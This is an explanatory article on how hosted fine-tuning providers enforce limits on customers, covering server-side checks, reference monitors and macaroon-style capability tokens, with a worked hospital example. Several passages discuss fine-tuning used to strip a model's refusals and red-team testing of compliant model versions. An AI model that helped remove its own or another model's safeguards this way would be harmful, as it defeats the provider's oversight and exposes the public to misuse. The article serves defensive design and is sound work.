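# Enforcing limits on fine-tuning customers from the provider's side

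## What can a fine-tuning customer change, and what do providers want to limit?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on new material, usually to make it better at one kind of work. Several companies, called providers here, sell it as a hosted service and keep the model on their own servers. The customer, an organisation that wants a specialised version, sends data and instructions over the internet, then uses the changed model by sending it requests. Most customers want something harmless, such as a house style. But the same process can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, or teach it a skill the provider doesn't want it to have, so providers want to limit what customers can change. They have to enforce those limits from their own side of the connection because they do not control the software that customers run.

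### The parts of a fine-tuning service

Suppose a hospital wants a hosted model to draft discharge notes, the summaries that doctors write when a patient goes home. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that turn input text into output text. Training adjusts those numbers. In supervised fine-tuning, the hospital uploads examples that each pair a patient's record with the note a good doctor wrote from it, and the provider's machines adjust the weights so that the model's drafts come closer to the doctors' notes. *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, Microsoft's guide to the service on its Foundry cloud platform, sets a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with fifty good ones, though Microsoft expects useful results to take hundreds or thousands.

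Reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't require example answers. The model writes drafts, a grader (a program or a second model) scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to write drafts like the high-scoring ones. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes this cycle, with the customer defining the reward. The hospital's grader might give points for listing every medicine and deduct them for running over a page. If it doesn't check whether the doses are right, the training doesn't push the model to get them right.

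Fine-tuning services commonly leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, using a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For example, LoRA can freeze a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, about 16.8 million numbers, and add to it the product of two smaller tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Together, the smaller tables hold about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the original. The provider can therefore keep a single copy of the base model and load each customer's adapter when that customer sends a request.

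A small adapter can affect abilities the customer did not target. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that Thomson Reuters began with simple LoRA tuning of commercial models, which improved the models on the targeted tasks but made other abilities worse.

A checkpoint is a saved state of the trained weights. Microsoft's service saves one after each full pass through the training data. Each checkpoint is a working model that the hospital can deploy, train further or copy to another of its accounts. A rule that covers only the original training job therefore does not cover these later uses.

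### Four levels of control

How much a provider can see and decide depends on which parts of the training the customer supplies. We can number the possibilities from least customer control to most.

At level 1, the customer supplies only data. The hospital uploads a file and picks a few settings. In Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, these include the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter and a multiplier on how far each step moves the weights. The provider chooses the training method, runs every step and can read the whole dataset before training starts.

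At level 2 the customer also supplies the reward. In Amazon Bedrock, customers can write a grader as code that runs on Amazon's Lambda service, or set up a second model as judge (AWS, *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*). The provider still runs the training, but what the model learns now depends on how its outputs are scored during training. The provider therefore learns less by reading the uploaded files in advance.

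At level 3 the customer writes the training loop, the code that chooses the data, the loss (the quantity training tries to reduce) and the update at each step. Thinking Machines Lab, a US start-up, sells such a service, called Tinker. According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the customer keeps the data, the loop, the loss and the rewards, and calls a few functions that run the heavy arithmetic on the company's processors. The hospital's engineers could change the purpose of the training partway through, and the provider would see only the next request.

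At level 4, the customer runs the hardware. The hospital keeps the weights on its own machines and can train and use the model without sending the provider any requests, so the provider cannot block either activity through its server.

### Request limits and behaviour limits

Here, "usage limits" means any limit on using or modifying the model. This includes quotas, such as a maximum number of requests per minute or dollars per month, which is what the term usually means in cloud computing.

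A request limit is a rule about which operations a customer may call, on which objects, and in what amounts. It may depend on the user's role. On Microsoft's platform, for example, a person with the Foundry User role may train a model, but only an owner may deploy it. A limit may also apply to a particular object, as when the hospital's contractor may continue training only from the discharge-note checkpoint. Or it may set an amount; AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning* gives a maximum of 20,000 prompts. In each case, the server can decide whether to allow a request when it arrives, based on the request and the server's records.

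A limit that a server can check isn't necessarily strict. Microsoft automatically pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job once it has cost $5,000, but the customer can then resume it with no further cost limit. The pause protects customers from a surprising bill, but it would not stop one who was determined to keep training.

A behaviour limit is a rule about what the trained model may do or be good at. For example, the hospital's model must still refuse to help someone make a nerve agent, must not become better than the base model at breaking into computer systems, and must not put one patient's details into another patient's note. The provider can't check any of these limits by reading the fields in a request, so it has to try the model on test inputs and infer how it behaves on others.

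A model that passes every test prompt may still fail on others. If a provider runs *n* test prompts on a model with a true failure rate of *p*, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5 per cent once *p* is larger than about 3/*n*. So 3,000 prompts without a failure support, at 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the model fails less than once in a thousand prompts. That claim holds only for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts, and someone looking for failures will choose prompts differently.

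Providers have good reason to worry that customers will use fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals. Before releasing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines trained versions of them to comply with harmful requests, to see what a determined user could get out of them. These versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking tasks than other public models already did. Even so, the company concluded in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusal cannot count as a durable safeguard once a model's weights are public. A similar concern applies to hosted models, because customers can fine-tune them without having the weights.

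A service can make a request limit depend on a behaviour test. At Microsoft, for example, when a customer pauses a training job, the checkpoint becomes available to deploy only after safety evaluations are complete. A server can enforce this rule without exception, but the provider can only estimate whether the evaluations caught everything that matters.

### Who breaks a limit

A customer may break the rules through carelessness. For example, a hospital clerk who uploads the wrong folder can train patients' names into an adapter. A dishonest customer signs up intending to break the rules, and may open many accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns to copy the abilities of its Claude models, often through networks of fraudulent accounts. These campaigns used queries rather than fine-tuning, but a fine-tuning service has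 the same problem, because the name on an account may not show who is using it.

Contractors pose a different problem. Few hospitals employ people who train language models, so a hospital may give an outside firm its key, the secret string that identifies its account. An ordinary key lets the firm do whatever the hospital could. The firm might train a model for another client, or keep using the key after the contract ends.

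A thief who stole the hospital's key would have the same powers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some recent misuse of AI models involved credentials stolen or misappropriated from business customers, and that such cases are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Vetting the hospital more carefully would not have helped with the thief, and would have helped little with the contractor, because the hospital is honest in both cases. The damage depends largely on how much the hospital's key allows its holder to do.

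### Hosted access as a middle stage

Hosted fine-tuning gives customers more control over a model than a chat interface does, but less than released weights do. Through a chat interface, or a programming interface (API) for running the model, a customer can send text and get text back. A customer with released weights can do anything with them, and the developer cannot take them back. In 2022 Toby Shevlane used the term "structured access" for arrangements in which a developer lets outsiders interact with an AI system without handing it over.

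Thinking Machines has since given fine-tuning its own place on this scale. The company proposes that a release begin with limited access to run the model, then widen to monitored general access, then hosted fine-tuning, and then open weights. Each step should wait for evidence that supports it, and a model might stay at one stage. The company accepts that fine-tuning "raises the misuse ceiling" above what running the model alone allows, but it ranks the risk below that of released weights because the provider can still monitor usage, maintain guardrails and revoke access.

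Some of these powers are more reliable than others. A provider can revoke access by refusing requests, but this doesn't affect a checkpoint the customer has already exported. Monitoring depends on what the provider can see and understand, which shrinks as the customer moves from level 1 to level 3. Thinking Machines also sells the service it recommends as the middle stage, and it is still disputed how much safer that stage is than open weights.

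### The market in late 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is withdrawing from self-serve fine-tuning, the kind a customer can start without a special arrangement. OpenAI set out the withdrawal in three steps:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run fine-tuning could not start.
- From 2 July 2026, organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days could not create new jobs.
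- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers lose the ability to create new jobs.

Tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027, so a hospital that trained a model over the New Year would have about two weeks to use it. Reinforcement fine-tuning seems to have ended earlier. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of o4-mini, and a customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* said o4-mini was the only model OpenAI still offered for the method.

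The large cloud platforms still run managed jobs, at levels 1 and 2, on closed models (those whose weights the developer has not released). Microsoft will allow training of GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027, three months after OpenAI's cut-off. In May 2026 it also moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to "gated" general availability. A customer whom OpenAI turns away may therefore be able to tune a model from the same family through Microsoft. Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, and offers reinforcement fine-tuning on two older Gemini models. In July 2026 AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's Nova models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024.

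The models that customers can fine-tune are not the strongest on sale. Google made three Gemini 4 models generally available between 10 and 18 November 2026, but announced no tuning for any of them between 1 and 23 November. OpenAI already recommends GPT-6.1 models as replacements for GPT-5.

Level 3 has grown mostly around open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Tinker launched in October 2025 with 14 of them and has added more than 20 since. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* is a similar service, in which the customer writes the training loop and Together runs the machines. Fireworks AI, which also hosts models for other companies, has removed its managed reinforcement jobs, so customers' own code now computes the reward and drives the training through an API. Some customers have gone further. Thomson Reuters, after its trouble with tuned commercial models, now starts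 from an open-weight model and trains it in several stages on its own data.

A limit on fine-tuning achieves less when the model's weights are public, because a customer who dislikes the provider's rule can download the model and train it elsewhere. The rule then protects the provider's machines and accounts more than it protects the public from the changed model. The harder case is a closed model that customers can train with a loop they write themselves, and there are few examples on the market. Thinking Machines may have come close in November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) that the company had launched Inkling 2 Small as a model for developers to train further and would open its weights the following week. If Tinker already offered the model at launch, hosted fine-tuning was the only way an outsider could change it during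 those few days.

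## Why can't the customer's own software enforce the limit?

Customers usually reach a fine-tuning service through a library, a package of ready-made code that their engineers install. The library runs on the customer's machine, so a customer who wants to break a limit can edit the library or do without it. Checks in the library would still be a convenient way to catch mistakes, since it already handles every setting the engineers choose and could stop with an error when one breaks a rule.

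### What the server receives

Security engineers use the term "trust boundary" for the line between the machines an organisation controls and the machines it doesn't. In hosted fine-tuning, that line runs between the hospital's computers and the provider's server, and the provider sees only the messages that cross it. A request to start a job is a short message containing the hospital's key, the name of an operation, and settings such as the base model and the training file. Nothing in the message proves which program wrote it. Encrypting the connection stops outsiders from altering the message, but it doesn't stop the hospital from writing the message with a different program.

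Customers need no special skill to do without the official library. Nebius' *How to fine-tune your custom model*, a guide from a cloud company, gives instructions for both Python and cURL, a common command-line program for sending web requests. The Python version uses OpenAI's library rather than one from Nebius, because Nebius' server accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Google Cloud's *Tuning API* also documents a plain web request alongside its Python code. North-Shore-AI's *Tinkex.ServiceClient* describes an independent client for Tinker, the service on which customers write their own training loop, in another programming language, Elixir.

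Requests often carry a header that names the library and its version, but the sender writes that header too. Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient*, the reference for Tinker's official library, lists a setting that lets customers add their own headers to every request.

Relying on the customer's software to enforce a limit is a recognised design fault. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists it as *CWE-602*, "client-side enforcement of server-side security", in which a server relies on the client, the program at the user's end, to protect the server. In MITRE's example, a server accepts one command that checks a password and another that changes a user's address. The official client sends the address command only after the password check succeeds, so the server carries out that command without confirming that the check took place. An attacker who deletes the password step from the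 client can change other people's addresses.

Commercial products still ship with this fault. GCVE's *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security* lists 285 vulnerabilities that refer to it. One, published on 13 October 2026, is in RUGGEDCOM CROSSBOW, a product for managing industrial devices. Its server did not properly check who was allowed to schedule special operations, so a user with minimal privileges could schedule them.

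### A rank limit inside the library

Suppose the provider wants to cap adapters at rank 16. Rank is the narrow dimension of a LoRA adapter's two small tables, so it sets how many numbers the customer can train. Rank 64 allows four times as many as rank 16. The provider may want the cap because larger adapters use more memory, or because it hopes a smaller adapter will learn less.

It puts the cap in its library:

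```python
def start_job(model, file, rank=16):
    if rank > 16:
        raise ValueError("rank must be 16 or less")
    return send({"model": model, "file": file, "rank": rank})
```

An engineer at the hospital who asks for rank 64 gets an error, and the server receives nothing. But the engineer can read the function and run only its last line:

```python
send({"model": "base-large", "file": "notes", "rank": 64})
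```

The server in this example accepts any rank, so it trains a rank-64 adapter. A customer could also get past the cap by deleting the check from the library or sending the request with cURL, so the cap limits only customers who choose to follow it.

Some real libraries contain such checks. The code change *Fix adapter_size parameter handling to match enum values* made an early version of Google's Python library raise an error before sending a request if the adapter size was not 1, 4, 8 or 16. But LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects to many AI services, builds Google's tuning request itself and copies in whatever adapter size its user supplies.

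Google's own lists of adapter sizes don't match either. The old Python check rejected size 2, which Google Cloud documents as valid for Gemini 2.5 models. Google Cloud's *enum SupervisedHyperParameters.Types.AdapterSize*, from a library for another programming language, includes 32, twice the documented maximum for those models. If the libraries were the only check, the limit would depend on which one a customer had installed. These mismatches don't show that Google's server accepts a size it shouldn't.

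### What makes a check hold

The problem is older than the web. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including people who wrote their own programs for it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that the controls on commercial systems existed to contain accidents, because their designers had never seriously considered a legitimate user who attacked the system on purpose. The study's answer was a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt to use a program, a file or a device with a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

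- The system must invoke it every time.
- Users must not be able to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The rank check in the library fails the first two requirements, because the customer can bypass it with cURL or rewrite it. At two lines, it is small enough to verify, but verifying it doesn't help, because the provider would be verifying its own copy and the customer may be running a different one.

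Moving a check to a machine the provider controls does not automatically satisfy the requirements. Anderson applied them to a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but this check did not always run, because the computer suspended it while the operating system was doing work on the program's behalf, such as reading a file. Counting the operating system as part of the reference monitor would have made the monitor too large to analyse completely, since the operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. Attempts to break into GCOS III had repeatedly succeeded.

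Anderson wanted a small mechanism partly because break-in tests can reveal flaws but can't show that a system is secure. A two-line rank check on a server could feasibly be proved correct, but an entire fine-tuning service couldn't. This is one reason to keep the code that makes access decisions separate from the code that trains.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder broadened the requirement to check every time in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under their principle of complete mediation, the system must check every access to every object for authority. The server therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Relying on stored decisions also becomes risky. Suppose the server checks the hospital's contractor on Monday and stores the answer. If the hospital withdraws the contractor's permission on Tuesday and the server doesn't update the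 stored answer, the contractor can carry on training.

Complete mediation does not determine how much each user should be allowed to do. For that, Saltzer and Schroeder proposed least privilege, the principle that each program and user should have only the permissions the job needs. A contractor hired to improve the discharge-note model, for example, needs to train from one checkpoint. If the hospital gives the contractor its ordinary account key, the contractor can do far more than that, even if the server checks every request perfectly. The hospital could instead give the contractor a capability token, a credential that carries a stated right.

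### Moving the limit to the server

To enforce the cap of 16, the provider has to check it on the server before training starts, and comparing one number with 16 isn't enough.

The server must first check that the rank is a whole number. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, warned that users who cannot program a system directly can still probe it with false or nonsense parameters. For example, Python's standard reader for JSON, the text format most of these services use, accepts the value NaN ("not a number"). Python treats "NaN > 16" as false, so a server that rejected only ranks above 16 would accept NaN and might crash later in code that expected a valid rank.

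The server needs to enforce a minimum rank as well as a maximum, and it needs a rule for missing values. At Nebius, LoRA is off by default, and a job without LoRA trains all the model's weights. If a provider with that default checked the rank only when a request included one, a customer could escape the cap by leaving LoRA out. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system defines what is permitted and refuses everything else, guards against this. Here the server would accept a job only if LoRA is on and the rank is a whole number from 1 to 16.

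The right maximum adapter size may depend on the base model. Google documents sizes up to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only up to 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A provider with limits like these has to look up the base model before it can check the requested size, and refuse models that aren't on its list.

Checkpoints are easy to overlook when enforcing a rank limit. On Tinker, a customer can start a training run from saved weights by giving their path. The library function for this has no rank setting, so the rank has to come from the weights. If a provider capped rank at 16 but checked only the rank field of new jobs, a customer could keep training an old rank-64 checkpoint. The server should therefore look up the checkpoint in its own records and read the rank and base model there.

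The server also has to check who owns the checkpoint. Otherwise anyone with an account who learned the path to the hospital's model could train from it, even if the rank they requested was within the limit. Tinker lets one account load another's weights if the request includes an access token for them, so in that case the server has to check the token.

The server should make all these checks when it creates a training run, whichever route the request took. Tinker's library has separate functions for starting from a base model, from saved weights, and from saved weights plus the optimiser's state (the running averages the training method keeps between steps). A provider that wrote the rank check separately for each function could easily forget one. MITRE recommends managing trust centrally for the same reason.

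Saturn Cloud's *Fine-Tuning Jobs* describes a service built roughly this way. The platform checks the base model against a list of allowed models and the settings against permitted ranges, then checks the dataset's status, format and organisation. The platform writes the full training configuration, and the customer supplies no training script. The customer therefore has few ways to slip in a setting the platform hasn't checked, but also loses the freedom that customers pay for at level 3.

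### What checks in the library are good for

A check in the library still saves time, because an engineer who types 160 instead of 16 gets an error before uploading anything. Together AI has a command that prints a model's limits, including the maximum LoRA rank, so customers can plan jobs within them. Tinker's library rejects a customer's loss function if it contains constructs that the service doesn't support. If the function passes and Tinker's server supports running it, the library uploads it to run on Thinking Machines' own machines. The early check helps honest engineers, but a server that runs customers' code also needs to check what it receives.

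Library checks can also help a provider spot an attack. If the official library never sends a rank above 16, a request for rank 64 came from an altered copy or another program. MITRE lists this kind of signal among the benefits of client-side checks. The signal is weaker on services that allow other clients, since an honest customer using something like LiteLLM could request rank 64 without ever seeing the official library's error message.

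Saltzer and Schroeder observed that features for preventing mistakes can make any remaining breach likely to be deliberate, but they did not count such features as security. A hospital that worries mainly about its own clerks may mostly want to prevent mistakes. The provider also has to plan for the contractor and the thief, who may break the limit deliberately.

### The case for trusting some clients

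Where a design needs some trust between client and server, MITRE recommends integrity checks and strong authentication, so that the server accepts input only from a trusted source. A provider might want such a design if it sells only to thirty hospitals, knows the staff at each, and wrote the software they use, since treating them all as attackers may seem excessive.

The provider could sign its application cryptographically so that the hospital's computers can detect an altered copy. This protects an honest hospital from criminals who try to swap in a tampered version. It gives the provider much less protection, because the hospital's administrators control the computer that verifies the signature. The provider might also hide a secret in the application and have the application stamp every request with it, but a determined customer can extract the secret from a program on its own machine.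 Saltzer and Schroeder thought it unrealistic to keep the design of any widely distributed system secret, and a secret that ships in every copy has the same weakness.

Attested devices give the server better evidence. Special hardware in the customer's machine signs a report of which software the machine has loaded, and the server checks the report before accepting requests. The report can provide evidence of facts that a request doesn't contain, such as whether the hospital's training loop ran an approved program for removing patients' names. This evidence is reliable only if the customer can't tamper with the hardware, and the approved program may still have bugs. Attestation adds nothing for a rank limit, since the server can read the rank directly.

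Saltzer and Schroeder counted contracts among the external mechanisms that can help protect a computer system. A contract can require the hospital to use its model only for discharge notes, whereas a check on a training request can't establish how the model will be used. Penalties also give the hospital a reason to supervise its contractor. But a thief has signed no contract, and a customer who opened an account under a false name may be impossible to sue.

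An audit clause lets the provider inspect what the customer did, but only afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this approach to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a burglar can break into but not without leaving visible damage. They warned that a computer break-in often leaves no such evidence, because a clever attacker can erase the records. Logs on the hospital's machines could be erased in the same way, so the provider is better off auditing its own server's logs. If those logs include the rank of every job, the server had each rank before training began and could have refused the job then.

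## How does a capability token carry a limit?

A capability token is a credential that names a resource and grants the right to use it in specified ways. The customer stores the token, which contains the limits. When the hospital's contractor attaches it to a training request, the provider's server reads the limits, confirms that nobody has removed or altered any of them, and checks the request against them. The hospital can also make a more restricted copy for someone else without asking the provider.

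### One reference that names and permits

The idea dates from the 1960s, when programs belonging to different people began to share one computer. Dennis and Van Horn (1966), in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, proposed that the operating system keep a list of capabilities for each running computation. Each entry pointed to one object, such as a block of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it, for example read it but not change it. A program used an object by giving the number of its entry in the list. The program couldn't write its own entries, and giving a number with no entry caused an error. Levy's *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of these systems, credits Dennis and Van Horn with introducing the word "capability".

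Their design let one computation set up another and grant it some of its own capabilities. The first computation could weaken a capability when granting it, for example from read-and-write to read-only, but could never grant more than it had. Security engineers now call this attenuation, which means deriving from one right a weaker right that permits only a subset of the same actions.

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) develops the idea into the object-capability model, in which a piece of software can affect another only by sending messages to things it holds references to. A plain reference lets the receiver call everything the target offers, permanently and unconditionally. To grant less, the giver hands over a reference to a small intermediary that forwards some messages to the target and drops the rest.

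Most online services use access lists instead. The server keeps a list of who may use each resource, and an ordinary account key only identifies who is asking. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a user exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. This is convenient but gives software far more power than its job requires. Miller's example is Solitaire, which on an ordinary desktop computer can do anything its user can. Similarly, a hospital script that only checks whether a training job has finished may have the power to delete every model in the account.

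### The confused deputy

Ambient authority can also lead a well-behaved program to do damage on someone else's behalf. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story of this happening at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, in a directory called SYSX. The company wanted the compiler to record which language features people used. These records went in STAT, a file in the same directory, so the company gave the compiler permission to write files anywhere in SYSX. The directory also held BILL, the company's billing records. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered BILL. When the compiler tried to open that file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler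 overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

The compiler was working for both the company and the user, and could not indicate whose permission it meant to use. One obvious fix Hardy considers is to have the compiler refuse file names in SYSX, but some users might have good reason to write there. Another is to have it refuse BILL by name, but someone would have to update it whenever another sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its own permission and its user's, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

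With capabilities, the user passes the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A user who has no capability for BILL can't pass one. The compiler writes its statistics using a separate capability for STAT.

A fine-tuning service could make the compiler's mistake. Its training machines can read every customer's checkpoints, so if they use their own permission to load whatever path a request names, nothing checks who owns the checkpoint. If they instead pass the contractor's token to the storage system along with the path, the storage system can check the contractor's right to that checkpoint. The programmers still have to make sure the service uses the right token for each path. Miller and colleagues warn that a program that tries every key it holds until one works can still make the same mistake.

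A token sent over the internet can limit what its holder does, but it can't by itself control who gets a copy. In this respect it is weaker than a true object capability. In an object-capability system, Alice can give Bob access to something only if she already has a reference to Bob, so a designer can keep Bob out by never connecting them. A token is a string of characters, so the hospital can email it to anyone.

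### Building the chain

The best-known token with built-in attenuation is the macaroon, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed as a better kind of web cookie (*Macaroons*, 2014). It consists of an identifier, a list of caveats and a signature. Each caveat is a condition that must be true for the server to accept a request.

The signature comes from HMAC, a standard function that combines a secret key and a message into a short string, commonly 256 bits long. Anyone with the key can recompute the string, but others can't feasibly produce the right string for a new message or recover the key from a string.

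Suppose the provider wants to give the hospital a token that caps adapters at rank 16. It picks a random secret *K* and an identifier *id*, stores them with the hospital's account, and computes:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  id)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "rank <= 16")
```

The first result, s0, is the key for the second. The provider sends the hospital the identifier, the caveat and s1, and keeps K and s0 to itself.

The hospital then hires a contractor to improve its discharge-note model by the end of February. On its own computer, without contacting the provider, it adds two more caveats:

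```
s2 = HMAC(s1, "checkpoint = notes-v3")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 2027-03-01")
```

It gives the contractor the identifier, the three caveats and s3, but not s1 or s2.

On 10 February the contractor asks to continue training from notes-v3 and attaches the token. The server does the following:

1. It looks up K under the identifier.
2. It recomputes s0, s1, s2 and s3 from K and the text of the caveats, and checks that its s3 matches the one in the token.
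3. It tests every caveat. Its own records show that the checkpoint's adapter has rank 16, the checkpoint is the permitted one, and its clock reads 10 February.

The server accepts the request because the signature matches and all three caveats are true. If the contractor sends the same request on 2 March, the signature will still match but the third caveat will be false, so the server will refuse it.

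### Why the contractor can tighten the token but not loosen it

A contractor who wants to continue past the deadline might delete the third caveat. The server would then recompute the chain only as far as s2 and require s2 as the signature. The contractor has s3 but not s2. The hospital computed s3 using s2 as the key, so recovering s2 from s3 would require breaking HMAC. Changing the date to 2028 also fails, because the contractor would need s2 to compute the new signature, HMAC(s2, "time < 2028-03-01").

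The contractor can add a later deadline to the end of the list by computing s4 = HMAC(s3, "time < 2028-03-01"). The server will accept that signature but enforce both deadlines, so access still ends on the earlier date. In general, if *R* is the set of requests a token permits and *C* is the set that satisfies a new caveat, the extended token permits *R* ∩ *C*, which can't be larger than *R*.

That guarantee depends on how the server reads caveats as well as on the cryptography. Ptacek (2024), in *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, describes the macaroons used at Fly.io, a cloud hosting company, and gives the rule that the server tests each caveat on its own and rejects the request if any is false. Code that instead kept the last date it read would let the contractor's 2028 caveat extend the deadline, even though every signature was correct. Madden (2024), in slides on using macaroons with the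 web standard OAuth, gives the safe rule that the earliest expiry date applies.

*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines security for macaroon schemes and analyses several constructions against that definition. According to Birgisson and colleagues, its proofs also showed that any encryption used inside caveats must detect tampering as well as hide the contents.

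### The hospital still holds the wider token

After handing over the contractor's token, the hospital still has s1, so it can train from any of its checkpoints, in March or later, by sending its original token. The checkpoint and date caveats protect the hospital from its contractor, but they don't protect the provider from the hospital, which can also give the contractor its original token at any time.

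Only the rank caveat binds the hospital, because the provider added it before the token left its servers and the hospital never received s0. If the provider had sent s0 and relied on its library to add the rank caveat on the hospital's computer, an engineer there could have skipped that step, as with any other check in the library. The provider must therefore put every limit it wants to enforce on the hospital in the token as first issued, or in the server's own rules. Ptacek calls a token with no caveats a "god-mode token" and advises servers to refuse it.

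If the provider lowers its maximum rank to 8 and issues a new token with that caveat, the hospital can keep using the old token until it expires or the provider revokes it. The provider also has to consider all of a customer's tokens together, because a token that permits training but not export doesn't stop the customer from exporting with a second token that permits it.

Whoever holds K can remove caveats, since K is enough to compute a new chain from the start. Fly.io does this for customers' programs that need to run for months without a person logging in. A central service takes the customer's token and returns a copy without the login requirement or the expiry date, provided the caller proves that it could have met the login requirement. According to Fly.io's *Operationalizing Macaroons* (2025), that service is about 5,000 lines of code on isolated hardware, because the company wants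 to keep its root secrets away from complicated software. Anderson's 1972 requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse has the same purpose.

### Conditions that another service checks

The provider's server can check a rank or a date against its own records, but those records don't show whether the contractor's engineer still works for the contractor. Macaroons handle such conditions with third-party caveats, which require proof from another service.

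Suppose the hospital wants the token to work only for an engineer who has logged in to the hospital's own login service. The hospital shares a key *A* with that service. Before handing over the token, it picks a new random key *r* and extends the chain once more, with Enc standing for encryption under the key given first:

```
ticket    = Enc(A,  r and "user = engineer-4")
challenge = Enc(s3, r)
s4        = HMAC(s3, challenge and ticket)
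```

The contractor now receives s4 in place of s3. To use the token, the engineer takes the ticket to the login service, which decrypts it, finds the condition and asks the engineer to log in. If the login succeeds, the service builds a second, short-lived macaroon, called a discharge, using r as its root key:

```
d0 = HMAC(r,  ticket)
d1 = HMAC(d0, "time < 10:05 today")
```

The engineer sends both macaroons to the provider. The provider recomputes s3, uses it to decrypt the challenge and obtain r, and then uses r to check the discharge in the usual way. The provider needs no agreement with the login service and can't read the ticket, so it doesn't learn the engineer's name from the ticket. Birgisson and colleagues add a step in which the engineer's software ties the discharge to the main token by hashing their signatures together. Without this step, a dishonest server that received the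 discharge could reuse it elsewhere.

Fly.io uses this method for its ordinary logins. A customer's permissions token is useless without a discharge from the login service, so Ptacek considers it almost safe to email. Ptacek also built a Slack bot that can discharge caveats, although Fly.io's platform contains nothing specific to Slack.

The hospital can use its own login service to restrict its contractor, but the provider can't rely on that service to restrict the hospital, which could configure it to approve everyone. If the provider wants independent approval for certain requests, it has to choose the approving service and, before issuing the token, write into it a caveat requiring that service's approval.

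### Checking a token without the power to create one

HMAC uses the same key to create a signature and to check it, so every machine that can fully verify macaroons could also issue them. Fly.io has thousands of servers and didn't want a break-in at one of them to let an attacker issue macaroons. Any server can test caveats, but it sends signatures to the central service for checking. Servers cache the results and answer over 98 per cent of checks from the cache. Caching is especially effective because the signatures are chained, so a server that has checked one macaroon has the key it needs to check any macaroon derived from it.

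Public-key signatures avoid the problem. The provider signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key, which is useless for signing. The provider can put the public key on every training machine, or let an outside auditor check tokens. Three designs take this route:

- **SPKI** (Simple Public Key Infrastructure), from the 1990s, uses signed certificates. The provider signs one stating what the holder of the hospital's key may do, and the hospital signs another for the contractor's key. The server permits only what every certificate in the chain permits. A certificate can also forbid its recipient to delegate further.
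- **Biscuit** is closer to a macaroon. The provider signs the first block of conditions together with a new public key, and gives the hospital the matching private key. To narrow the token, the hospital signs another block containing another new public key, then passes on only the newest private key. The earlier private key plays the part of s1. Holders write conditions in a version of Datalog, a small logic language.
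- **UCAN** (User-Controlled Authorization Network) names the recipient's public key in each delegation. The recipient must sign with the matching private key to use the right or pass it on, so a copied token is no use on its own.

In all three, the hospital keeps its wider right after delegating a narrower one, so the provider still has to put its limits in the first block or certificate.

Birgisson and colleagues accept that macaroons' only real advantages over systems like SPKI are efficiency and ease of adoption. On their server, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and a signature with RSA, an older public-key method, took 458. A public-key macaroon would also need a new RSA key pair for each handover, and generating one took 54,000 microseconds. Newer signature methods have cut those times considerably, and even 54 milliseconds is trivial next to a training job that runs for hours. A fine-tuning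 provider can therefore choose between HMAC and signatures mainly by who needs to check tokens, and HMAC is enough if only one server does.

### Stolen tokens

A macaroon is a bearer token, so the server accepts it from whoever presents it. If the contractor's token lacks the login caveat, a thief who copies it can train from notes-v3 until 1 March. That is harmful, but much less so than stealing the hospital's account key.

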